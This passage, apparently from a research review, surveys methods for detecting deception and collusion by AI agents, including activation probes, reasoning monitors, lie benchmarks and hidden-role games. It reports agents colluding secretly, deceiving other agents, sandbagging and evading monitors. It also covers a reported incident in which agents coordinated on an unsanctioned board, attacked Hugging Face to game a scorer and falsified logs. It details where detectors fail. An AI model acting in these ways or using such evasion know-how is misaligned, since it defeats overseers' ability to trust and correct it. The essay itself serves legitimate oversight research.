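An honest pair could also benefit from a private channel. In one example, an agent used the channel to claim a task and suggested that its partner choose another, so that they wouldn't both do the same job. Such coordination could lower the pair's regret without any plan to harm the others. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra way to communicate.

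Messages can also mislead in the other direction, because some coalitions discussed a selfish plan and then made ordinary choices, which the researchers call "collusion on paper." Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in advantage and the change in message score was −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but there is no sign that one measure could replace the other.

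An overseer who watched only the group's total reward would miss some collusion. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to favour themselves without lowering the total. When one member controlled the shared supplies, the total stayed close to that of honest groups, but the coalition usually did better than everyone else. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend watching agents in powerful positions more closely.

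The biggest obstacle to using coalition advantage in practice is having to know who is in the coalition. The researchers knew because they had created it. An overseer who didn't know would have to calculate the advantage for every possible group, and some honest groups would look like secret coalitions by chance.

### Reading the agents' activations

Rose and colleagues looked for collusion by probing the agents' activations, which developers can access for their own models and anyone can access for models with public weights. Researchers can also use probes to detect deception by a single speaker, but Rose and colleagues used them to test whether some unknown group of agents was working together. They call their set of tests NARCBench and their framework for combining evidence from several agents HELIOS.

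The main tests had four agents, two of whom colluded in half the runs. The colluders made a plan in private, and then all four agents talked in public. The researchers trained their probe to give each agent a suspicion score, using 50 scenarios in which a committee voted on a medical, financial or other decision and the colluders pushed for the worse option.

The researchers then tried the probe on two kinds of task it had not been trained on. The first covered six workplace and financial settings, including code review, news editing and stock trading, with 72 runs in total. The second was a blackjack game with 40 runs, in which one colluder tracked the cards and signalled to the other through ordinary table talk.

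There are several ways to turn four suspicion scores into a verdict on the group. One is to take the highest score. Another is to average the two highest scores and subtract the average of the two lowest. If the agents score 3, 2, 1 and 0, the highest score is 3 and the difference is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. If all four score 3, the highest score is still 3 but the difference is 0.

The highest score is useful when one agent stands out, and the difference is useful when two do. Using the difference also requires knowing how many agents are colluding. Rose and colleagues explain that nobody has found a test that is best for every coalition size and signal strength.

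They tried five methods on four models. One method ignored the suspicion scores and measured how similar the agents' activations were. The table gives the AUROC of the best and worst method for each model.

| Model | New settings, best | New settings, worst | Card game, best | Card game, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
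| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

In the card game, Claude models that read the conversations could not tell colluding games from honest ones without examples. Even with some of the probe's training examples, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games. The activations therefore contained evidence of collusion that the models reading the messages largely missed.

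But the best method varied from model to model. In the new settings, measuring the similarity of activations worked best for GPT-OSS and worst for the other three. An overseer would have to choose a method before knowing which agents were colluding, so the best scores are optimistic. (The figures for GPT-OSS in the new settings also cover only three of the six, because in the others it refused to collude or the attempt failed the researchers' checks.)

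False alarms are a more serious problem. With a threshold set to flag 1% of honest groups, the best method for Llama caught 38% of colluding groups in the new settings. If an overseer monitored 1,000 groups and ten were colluding, the method would catch about four of them and also flag about ten honest groups.

In the card game, one method caught every colluding group at the same nominal false-positive rate. But only 20 card games were honest, so one false alarm would have meant a rate of 5%. Even with no false alarms in 20 games, the true rate could easily be 10%. The 36 honest runs in the other settings are also too few to measure a rate of 1%.

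Larger groups made detection harder in the new settings. When Rose and colleagues put two colluding copies of Qwen among eight agents, the best AUROC was only 0.64, and it rose to 0.74 when four of the eight colluded. In the card game, nearly every method remained close to perfect.

The researchers had instructed all these agents to collude, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise agents with secret instructions. They tried to reduce this problem by varying the scenarios and giving all agents the same prompts during measurement. But the probe still needed to be tested on agents that had received no such instructions.

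Rose and colleagues used a task in which two agents had to check each other's work, but a fault prevented them from sending each other enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. A language model found written signs of coordination in only two of those rounds. The five detection methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and three were no better than guessing.

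The 229 rounds probably did not all involve collusion. An agent might approve work it cannot check because it is careless or inclined to agree, and one agent's approval is not enough to show a coalition. Rose and colleagues say they cannot yet tell deliberate collusion from poor judgement in these rounds. If many of the labels are wrong, the probe may have done better than its scores suggest, and the lack of written coordination would be unsurprising.

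### How often models choose to collude

How likely a flagged group is to be guilty depends on how common collusion is. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested how readily models accept tools for colluding in two four-player games, one about bluffing with cards and one about picking apples while keeping a shared river clean.

Before joining an alliance, a model was offered a secret tool to share with one partner, either a private channel or a source of strategic hints. The offer was openly described as unfair to the other players, and the model could refuse without penalty. Ten of 12 models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused.

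Accepting an offer created an alliance only if the partner also agreed. GPT-4.1 accepted the private channel every time, but only 30% of its offers produced an active alliance. For the hints, only 3% did. GPT-4.1 mostly chose Claude as its partner for these, and Claude refused.

Zeng and Rudzicz had instructed the models to maximise survival and points. When they removed this goal, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell from 100% to 24% for the hints and to 68% for the channel. The eight open-weight models behaved as before, so the instruction explains only some of the willingness to collude.

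Models that had refused the openly unfair offer often accepted a neutrally worded version that left out the unfairness. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one.

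Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses an openly unfair tool might still accept the same tool under another description. That seems right, but a player offered a private channel with no mention of unfairness might reasonably assume that the game allows it, so accepting the neutral offer is weaker evidence of a willingness to collude than accepting the openly unfair one.

The researchers also offered fair tools that every player could use. The ten models that had accepted the unfair tools accepted these 95% to 100% of the time, so they may have been willing to accept any useful tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools as well, so it is unclear whether it had refused the unfair ones because they were unfair. Only Qwen2.5-72B consistently accepted the fair tools and refused the openly unfair ones.

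These acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to how often agents collude at work, where they may have to find their own way to communicate and nobody asks each of them to join a coalition.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that each agent was supposed to work on alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated what the agents did, together with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents came to use an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

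Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. The agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, but reasoned that it would help the others.

The agents divided the work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point taken on work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

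The incident shows that agents can form a large, organised coalition without anyone assigning them to a team. In Werewolf, a fixed minority know each other from the start, but here agents joined over several days, and most of those on the board eventually took part. A detector that looks for a few agents who differ from an honest majority might fail in such a group.

The figures do not show how likely an agent is to collude in general, because METR studied the agents that used the board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Agents that never found the board had no comparable chance to join.

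The investigation also provides little evidence about how well an overseer could have detected the coalition at the time. Many messages contained open discussion of cheating, so a monitor with access to the board might not have needed subtle clues. But METR and OpenAI had agreed that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the investigation's scope. The investigators already knew that an attack had happened when they read the records, and they did not measure how often their methods would have flagged honest groups.

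The evidence was difficult to analyze even in hindsight. Three investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. The data also lacked a small fraction of the communication.

The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small tests of falsification, but could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated changes. Researchers who study hidden-role games can normally trust the log to show who did what, but an overseer investigating agents like these may first have to check whether the log is accurate.

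## Detectors that read a model's reasoning or activations

A developer overseeing its own model can examine the model's written reasoning and its activations, evidence that a player in Among Us lacks. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. A model can adapt its words to its audience, but it is much less clear how far it can control its activations.

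### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns activations into a suspicion score. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built theirs for Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. Phi-4 has 40 layers, and each updates the activations from the one before. Each token has 5,120 activations at every layer. The researchers mainly used the activations from layer 20.

They began with contrasting examples. One of their training sets paired the same questions and answers with an instruction to pretend to be either honest or dishonest. They ran Phi-4 on each example and recorded the activations for the last ten tokens.

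They then used logistic regression to find a weight for each of the 5,120 activations. The probe multiplies each activation h by its weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀h₅₁₂₀ + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the weights until dishonest examples tend to score near 1 and honest ones near 0. For example, a probe for a model with only two activations per token might have weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. A token with activations of 1 and 0.5 then has z = 1 and a score of 0.73. A token with activations of 0 and 1 has z = −1.5 and a score of 0.18.

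A message contains many tokens, so the overseer has to combine their scores. Averaging can miss a short lie in a long message, but using the highest score can flag a message because of a single odd word. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison of these methods on a different task, detecting high-stakes conversations, in which plain and weighted averages worked best.

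Finally, to set a threshold with a false-positive rate of about 1%, the overseer scores a large set of honest messages and picks the score that only 1% of them exceed. With 300 honest messages, that threshold depends on the three highest scores, so the probe's false-positive rate on new messages may be far from 1%.

### The Among Us probes

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested their probes on steps from Among Us games. A probe trained on a published set of honest and dishonest examples, none from Among Us, had an AUROC of 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying. They describe their probes as consistently scoring above 0.95, even when applied only to the deceptive statement and not to the reasoning before it.

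The probes did not work on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, when the prompt had no instruction about honesty. The researchers think this is because Phi-4 was not trying to deceive anyone. Given the start of a false answer about what happens if you cross your eyes for too long, it wrote that your eyes will get tired and sore. An overseer could not use a probe like this to catch honest mistakes.

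The game results depend on what counted as deception. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated every step for lying and deception, and its instructions included the player's role and private thoughts. Crewmates almost never lied, and the researchers describe the deception label as "very correlated" with being an impostor.

The impostor's role was also in its prompt. In the published example, the instructions begin with a statement that the player is an impostor and end with a list of all the impostors. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the role.

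A detector could score well using only the players' roles, as an invented example shows. Suppose impostors take 300 of 1,000 steps, and 270 of those are deceptive. Crewmates take the other 700, of which 14 are deceptive. A detector that flagged every impostor step would flag 270 of the 284 deceptive steps (95%) and 30 of the 716 honest ones (4%). Its AUROC would be about 0.95, although it could not distinguish an impostor's lies from the same impostor's true statements. If impostors lied in half their steps and crewmates never lied, the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.91 for detecting lies.

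Scoring only the words of a speech may not solve this. Each token's activations also reflect the text before it, so if the input includes the prompt, the speech's activations can still contain information about the role.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their probes might be responding to the role. They kept the prompts simple and examined the scores token by token. The scores generally rose as the model began to plan a deception, but they also rose on harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

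The best argument for the probes is that some were trained without any data from the game, so they could not have learned from labelled games that impostors are deceptive. But they were trained on instructions to be dishonest, and telling a player that it is an impostor is a similar instruction, so the probes may be detecting the role instead of the lies. A better test would compare true and false statements by the same impostors, because the published AUROCs combine impostors with crewmates.

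### Keeping the role the same

A study of other probes suggests this comparison could matter a great deal. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models yes-or-no questions, first as ordinary assistants and then in one of 15 roles, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The models answered correctly as assistants but gave false answers in their roles.

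The researchers first tested each probe on answers with their original instructions. They then placed the true and false answers after the same role instructions, so the instructions no longer indicated which answer was true.

They also tested whether probes confused honesty with obedience. In one example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while a wrong answer appears in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

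| What the probe learned from | Original instructions | Same role instructions | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Similar statements, with a different method of fitting | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
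| Simple facts, some after orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first two probes were trained on much the same kind of data as the Among Us probe that scored 0.99. One fell slightly below chance when the role stayed the same, and the other lost some accuracy.

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe themselves. They admit that its perfect score in the final column is unsurprising, because they trained it on examples in which answering truthfully meant disobeying. Its results on the roles are more impressive, because they did not train it on any roles.

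Given these results, the Among Us AUROCs are better evidence that a probe can recognise a model playing a deceptive role than that it can recognise a particular lie. The results don't prove that the Among Us probes failed in the same way, because they come from different models. The researchers also counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant, even if the role required that answer, and they inserted true answers into the role-play that the model would have been unlikely to give there.

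### Features labelled as deception

Another way to read activations, which doesn't need labelled examples of lies, is to use a sparse autoencoder. This second, smaller network describes the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model then names each feature after the kind of text that activates it. An overseer could look for features with names like "deception" and raise an alarm when they become active.

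In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models on a game based on Secret Hitler. They gave each model an invented record of play that stopped at a critical moment, when the other players were demanding to know which side the model was on. The model was secretly the fascist leader and would probably lose if it told the truth. Every model lied at least once, though some had as few as two trials.

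The researchers then examined features with names such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" in one set of autoencoders. Most stayed inactive during the lies, and the only one reliably active was named "secrecy in interactions". In Llama 3.3 70B, they also turned deception features up and down, but the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

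The two studies tested different things, so this result need not contradict the Among Us results. A feature called "deception and betrayal" may respond to stories about betrayal rather than to the model's own lies. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, and it can combine thousands of weak signals. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not train a probe on the game, so their results are evidence against trusting the names of features, not against probes.

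Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested features in Among Us and found that a feature's name did not reliably indicate how well it detected deception. A feature about promoting honesty had an AUROC of 0.967, and one for acts of deception scored 0.851. But a feature for "contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness" scored 0.182, and several honesty features did no better than guessing. An overseer without labelled examples would not have known which features to use.

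In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a model 149 prompts about insider trading. Ignoring the features' names, they compared the features active when the model made a trade with those active when it refused. The two groups looked clearly different, but the features that differed most concerned financial trades, securities regulation and code for executing trades. The researchers may only have separated answers that made a trade from answers that didn't, which an overseer could do by reading them.

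### Testing different kinds of lie

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on several kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, in seven datasets.

The datasets differ in why the model lies and how the researchers know what it believes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes several. In one, the researchers tell a model to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, they train a model to know the user's gender but keep it secret, and count it as lying if it denies knowing. In a third, the model answers a multiple-choice question about dangerous biology or hacking, and the answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the researchers had already established that the model believes. These labels don't depend on whether the model belongs to a deceiving team.

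*The Geometry of Lies* reports results for three probes on one dataset, which covers what models say about their own knowledge of dangerous subjects. A probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest did not detect the lies, and neither did a probe that read the model's activations after a question about whether its last answer was deceptive. A third probe, trained on Liars' Bench itself, did detect them.

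The activations therefore contained evidence of these lies, but the first two probes had not learned to use it. This is a serious problem for an overseer, who may have no labelled examples of a new kind of lie until someone catches it by other means. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites evidence that models can represent types of deception differently, although some of the representations overlap heavily. If so, a probe that works on one type may miss another.

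### A broader set of labels

The obvious remedy is to train detectors on many kinds of lie at once. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including games run with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Among Us software. They labelled a transcript as false only if the model's last answer included something the model believed to be false.

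Most of the examples start with a true or false answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, and "no" is the reverse. A probe therefore has to relate the reply to the earlier answer, and can't succeed just by recognising a deceptive conversation or a particular reply.

The researchers tested their probes on SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was much larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the best probe for one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, had a detection rate at least 25 percentage points higher on steps after the secret task had begun.

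The test also made it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting secret instructions. Steps that an agent took after receiving the instructions but before starting the secret task counted as honest.

But the 1% false-positive rate applies to each step. If an honest agent takes 100 steps and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The researchers also set the threshold using the test data, so the rate on new data could be higher. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

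In their most interesting test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models whether they had a particular hidden goal. The conversation alone could not reveal a lie, because two models could give the same denial and, depending on how researchers had trained them, it could be true for one and false for the other. The probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight such models, and 0.63 on the one where they did worst. A much simpler method, which compared how likely the model was to admit or deny deception when asked directly, did about as well. Its median AUROC was 0.913, and the probe's was 0.908.

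One of these models promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. An auditor who questioned the model as a free user would therefore have found almost nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model might not, in some sense, believe it had the goal when talking to free users.

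These probes are also not designed to detect true but misleading statements. Milkowski and Weninger classified most deception in their Among Us games as vague, evasive talk, much of which a detector of false statements could miss.

### Reading the written reasoning

A model sometimes writes down its plan, so an overseer can read it without a probe. In one of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games, an impostor wrote that it could use its assigned chore as an alibi while it looked for an isolated crewmate. A player who heard only the alibi would have had to check it against other evidence. According to Winsome Marketing's summary of an OpenAI study with 13 evaluations, monitors that read models' reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only their actions.

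Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down the thoughts that matter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's "monitorability" was lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. According to Forkast, Astra scored 60.9% for such control, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

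In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes sabotage a task without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI had mostly told the model to evade monitoring, so the tests measure its ability to do so rather than its tendency to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking reasoning.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol. This is encouraging, but it is harder to interpret because Astra is also less monitorable. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, it would flag Astra half as often even if both models misbehaved equally. OpenAI does have other evidence that Astra is better aligned.

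Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, which can reuse the same layers to do more work internally. Some safety researchers worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI says its results show the importance of auditing methods that use more than written reasoning. Probes are one candidate, although Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test theirs on Astra.

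### Training with a lie detector

Developers may want to use a detector during training as well as afterwards. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Their version of the method described earlier used a probe as the detector. Careful reviewers usually rejected the lies it flagged, and ordinary reviewers usually preferred the lies it missed.

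A lie that the detector missed earned a higher reward than the truth. Training sometimes made the model honest and sometimes taught it to lie undetected. Honesty was more likely when the detector missed few lies, when the model learned from existing answers instead of experimenting with its own, and when training kept it close to an honest earlier version.

The detector always read the original model's activations, even when judging answers from the newly trained model. The trained model could therefore evade it only by changing its answers, so this setup did not test whether a model would learn to disguise its activations.

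The experiments used fairly small models, simulated reviewers and a single dataset, in which every lie directly contradicted something earlier in the conversation. The exact conditions for success could be quite different in other settings. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second monitor out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training.

### What conversation-only tests still add

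Many people who need to judge an AI system will never see its activations. A company negotiating with another company's agent sees only the messages, as does a customer asking a chatbot for advice. Hidden-role games measure detection under these conditions.

Researchers can also use social games to measure how much access to a model's reasoning or activations improves detection. Rose and colleagues' probes seemed more useful because they caught colluders in a card game when models reading the conversations did not. A fair comparison would test three kinds of detector on the same statements by the same impostors: one with only the conversation, one that also has the written reasoning, and one that has the conversation and the activations. Among Us software can already record all three types of data for an open model.

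A detector that reads only the conversation may also catch what a lie probe misses. If an agent wrongly believes it has fixed a program, such a detector could still catch the mistake if the agent's report contradicts an earlier message. It might also flag an impostor that keeps dodging questions, even if every answer is true.

A second method is most useful when it catches deceptive messages that the first one misses. A probe and a careful reader that each miss 30% of deceptive messages would together miss only 9% if their misses were independent, but 30% if they missed the same messages. Researchers could measure this overlap by testing both detectors on the same labelled game statements.

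## How lying in a game differs from misleading an overseer

A werewolf who claims to be a villager is playing the game as intended, but nobody asked an agent to tell its overseer that every test passed when some failed. Most of the evidence about detecting deception comes from players like the werewolf. How much of it applies to the agent depends on several differences between the two situations, some of which matter less than they first seem to.

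### When the rules allow lying

Werewolf tests how well a model can deceive, but it provides little evidence of how likely the model is to deceive outside the game. A model that lies in every round as a werewolf may never lie to a user, just as a good poker player may be honest about work expenses.

A model's ability to deceive still matters to an overseer. A model that can't keep its alibi consistent through three rounds of discussion in Among Us is unlikely to fool a careful auditor, even if it is inclined to try. Games also produce enough lies for researchers to test a detector.

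A game can also measure the propensity to deceive if it lets players choose their roles. In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), five players go on three missions, and before each one every player secretly decides to be a Cooperator or a Defector. They then play cards that help or harm the mission and argue about who played what. Cooperators earn points for helping and for exposing a Defector. Defectors earn a bonus if they do enough damage and escape accusation.

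The same rules apply in ten settings, including a fantasy quest, a hospital where Defectors secretly give some patients priority, and an insurance company where Defectors deny claims for profit.

Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models, most of them now well out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%, with the others between 53% and 89%. But when Claude did defect, it sabotaged more successfully than any other model. A game that assigned the roles would have measured only skill at sabotage, and so would have made Claude look like the greater danger.

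Defecting is harder to interpret than cooperating. The designers estimated that defecting scored more points on average, so a model playing only to win had a reason to defect. A model that cooperated was probably giving up points.

Olson and colleagues varied the setting because of the "magic circle", game scholars' idea that people inside a game suspend their ordinary obligations. On average, models defected more in a financial crisis than in the fantasy quest, where they should have defected most if this idea explained their behavior. Averaging the published rates over the 12 models gives 60% cooperation in the quest, 54% in the financial crisis and 86% at the insurance company. Individual models varied even more. Qwen2.5 cooperated 12% of the time in the quest and at least 71% of the time everywhere else, while Gemma 3 27B cooperated 85% of the time in the quest and 12% of the time as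 a police officer.

The setting matters a great deal, but "it's only a game" doesn't fully explain why. The realistic settings also had missions, points and a named role for deceivers, so a model could have treated all ten as games.

Olson and colleagues conclude that every model was willing to act unethically. That conclusion seems too strong for Claude. Nearly all its defections came in the fantasy quest and in a criminal setting with the morals reversed, where defecting seems to mean helping undercover police. In the other eight settings, it defected about 0.5% of the time.

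### Comparing what a model states with what it believes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures models' propensity to lie outside a game. It contains 1,500 examples, each about a question with a known answer. In each example, a "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing publicity for an organisation with something to hide.

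The researchers also asked the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers were consistent, the researchers treated them as the model's belief. Another model converted each answer to a simple value, such as "yes" or "11.4%", and a program compared the values. The program counted a lie if the tested model's statement under pressure differed from its belief, but not if the model dodged the question or had no consistent belief.

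Unlike a check against the facts, this method separates lying from honest error.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0%. No model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

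The score leaves out deception by omission. It also depends on the automatic steps, which matched hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. A pressure prompt is still an invented situation, which the model may not take seriously.

### A game with no deceiving role

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in a game that gives nobody a deceptive role. Four agents must each choose one of four rooms. Three contain food and the fourth is a "death room". One agent privately learns which room that is, and the others do not know that anyone has this information. The agents chat, then make a final choice.

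An agent alone in a room with food scores 2 points. Two agents that share the room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point.

An informed agent gives up little by being honest in this game. If everybody avoids the death room, four agents have to fit into three food rooms, so at best two score 2 and two score 1, an average of 1.5. If another agent walks into the death room, the informed agent can have a food room to itself and score 2. It therefore gains about half a point, while the group's total falls from 6 to 5.

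Each of eight models played the informed agent 49 times, and Casey and colleagues classified 73% of the 392 runs as deceptive. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 6% of its runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 deceived in all of theirs. The two Claude models mostly proposed the death room to another agent, while Grok mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that put someone else there.

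These figures use a very broad definition of deception, which includes keeping quiet. The researchers had told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret and that it should maximise its score, so one would expect it to keep quiet, much as a card player hides their hand. Only one of the 392 runs was classified as containing a false statement about a room's safety or about what the agent knew. Proposing the death room is harder to excuse, even when the agent says nothing false.

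The researchers then told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Opus 5 changed much, with its deception rate falling from 100% to 76%. Either the other models did not care whether another agent died, or they did not think anyone really would. The game can't show which. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may take consequences less seriously in a game than at work.

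### When everyone knows there is a deceiver

Unlike the villagers in Werewolf, the other agents in Four Bridges had no warning that anyone might deceive them, which makes them more like an overseer reading a routine report. In a second version, Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew where the death room was, but not which one.

Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to 0% and Opus 5's from 100% to 18%, while Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived in most runs. But the number of runs classified as false statements rose from 1 to 42. In nearly all of them, the informed agent denied having the information when asked.

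The alert audience therefore encountered less deception but more outright lies. If other settings work the same way, hidden-role games contain too many outright lies and too few omissions to represent the deception an unsuspecting overseer faces. A detector could do well on the games and still miss most of that deception.

Knowing that a deceiver is present also makes accusations much safer. Suppose a detector catches 80% of deceivers and wrongly flags 5% of honest agents. If p is the base rate, the share of its flags that are correct is

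0.8p / [0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)].

In a game with two deceivers among seven players, the detector flags 1.6 deceivers and 0.25 honest players on average, so about 86% of its flags are correct (1.6/1.85). If only one agent in 1,000 were deceptive, the same detection rate (80%) and false-positive rate (5%) would produce an average of 0.8 flagged deceivers and about 50 flagged honest agents per 1,000 agents. Only about 1.6% of the flags would then be correct.

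The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08% for half the flags to be correct at this base rate. Showing that a detector is that good would take about 3,700 honest cases with no false alarms, and few game studies include nearly that many.

Games are still informative despite this problem, because they can measure the detection and false-positive rates, which anyone can put into the formula with a different base rate. The two rates may not stay the same outside the game, however. The detector would also still be useful, since an overseer who thoroughly investigated the roughly 51 flagged agents would have an 80% chance of finding the deceiver, with about 5% of the work of investigating everybody.

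The base rate can also be high. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of coding agents' reports, which is higher than the share of deceivers in most hidden-role games. With the same detector, about 90% of the flags on such reports would be correct. A base rate of one in 1,000 may be realistic for planned sabotage, but it is far too low for reports that overstate what the agent did.

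Distrust can also do harm when the speaker is honest. In the original version of Four Bridges, agents who openly doubted an honest warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who did not. Doubt may not have caused all of this difference, but an overseer also makes a mistake by dismissing a true warning.

### Claims that the judge can't follow

Every villager in Werewolf understands what it means to be the Seer, but an overseer may have to assess a claim about protein chemistry or a change to thousands of lines of code. If the overseer cannot tell a sound argument from a faulty one, an agent can mislead them without a convincing manner or a consistent alibi. Werewolf hardly tests this, so its results may make detection look easier than it will be when the agent is the only expert.

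On the other hand, an overseer has more ways to check for deception than a villager, who hears one conversation once. The overseer can rerun the agent with a small change, ask a fresh copy the same question, plant a fault to see whether the agent reports it, or read the log. MASK does a version of this when it compares a model's answers under pressure with the same model's answers to neutral questions.

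FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, shows how much a record can help. It splits an agent's report into claims and checks each one against the log of the agent's work. On 419 real reports, it achieved a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) of 93%. Astra scored about 13 points lower when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, even though it could search the same logs.

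This is far better than models do from conversation alone, but the comparison slightly overstates the detector's advantage because the human annotators used the same kind of record as the detector to decide which reports were unfaithful. If a log was misleading or incomplete, the annotators and the detector could have made the same mistake.

Direct questions may also help. Casey and colleagues suspect that deception fell in their second version because the other agents kept asking who had the information. The informed agent then had to either tell the truth or tell a definite lie, which an overseer could at least check. Most models told the truth.

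### Models that recognise a test

Researchers don't need to hide from a model that Werewolf is a game, but tests of a model's propensity to deceive are informative only if it behaves as it would in ordinary use. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examined whether models take MASK's scenarios seriously.

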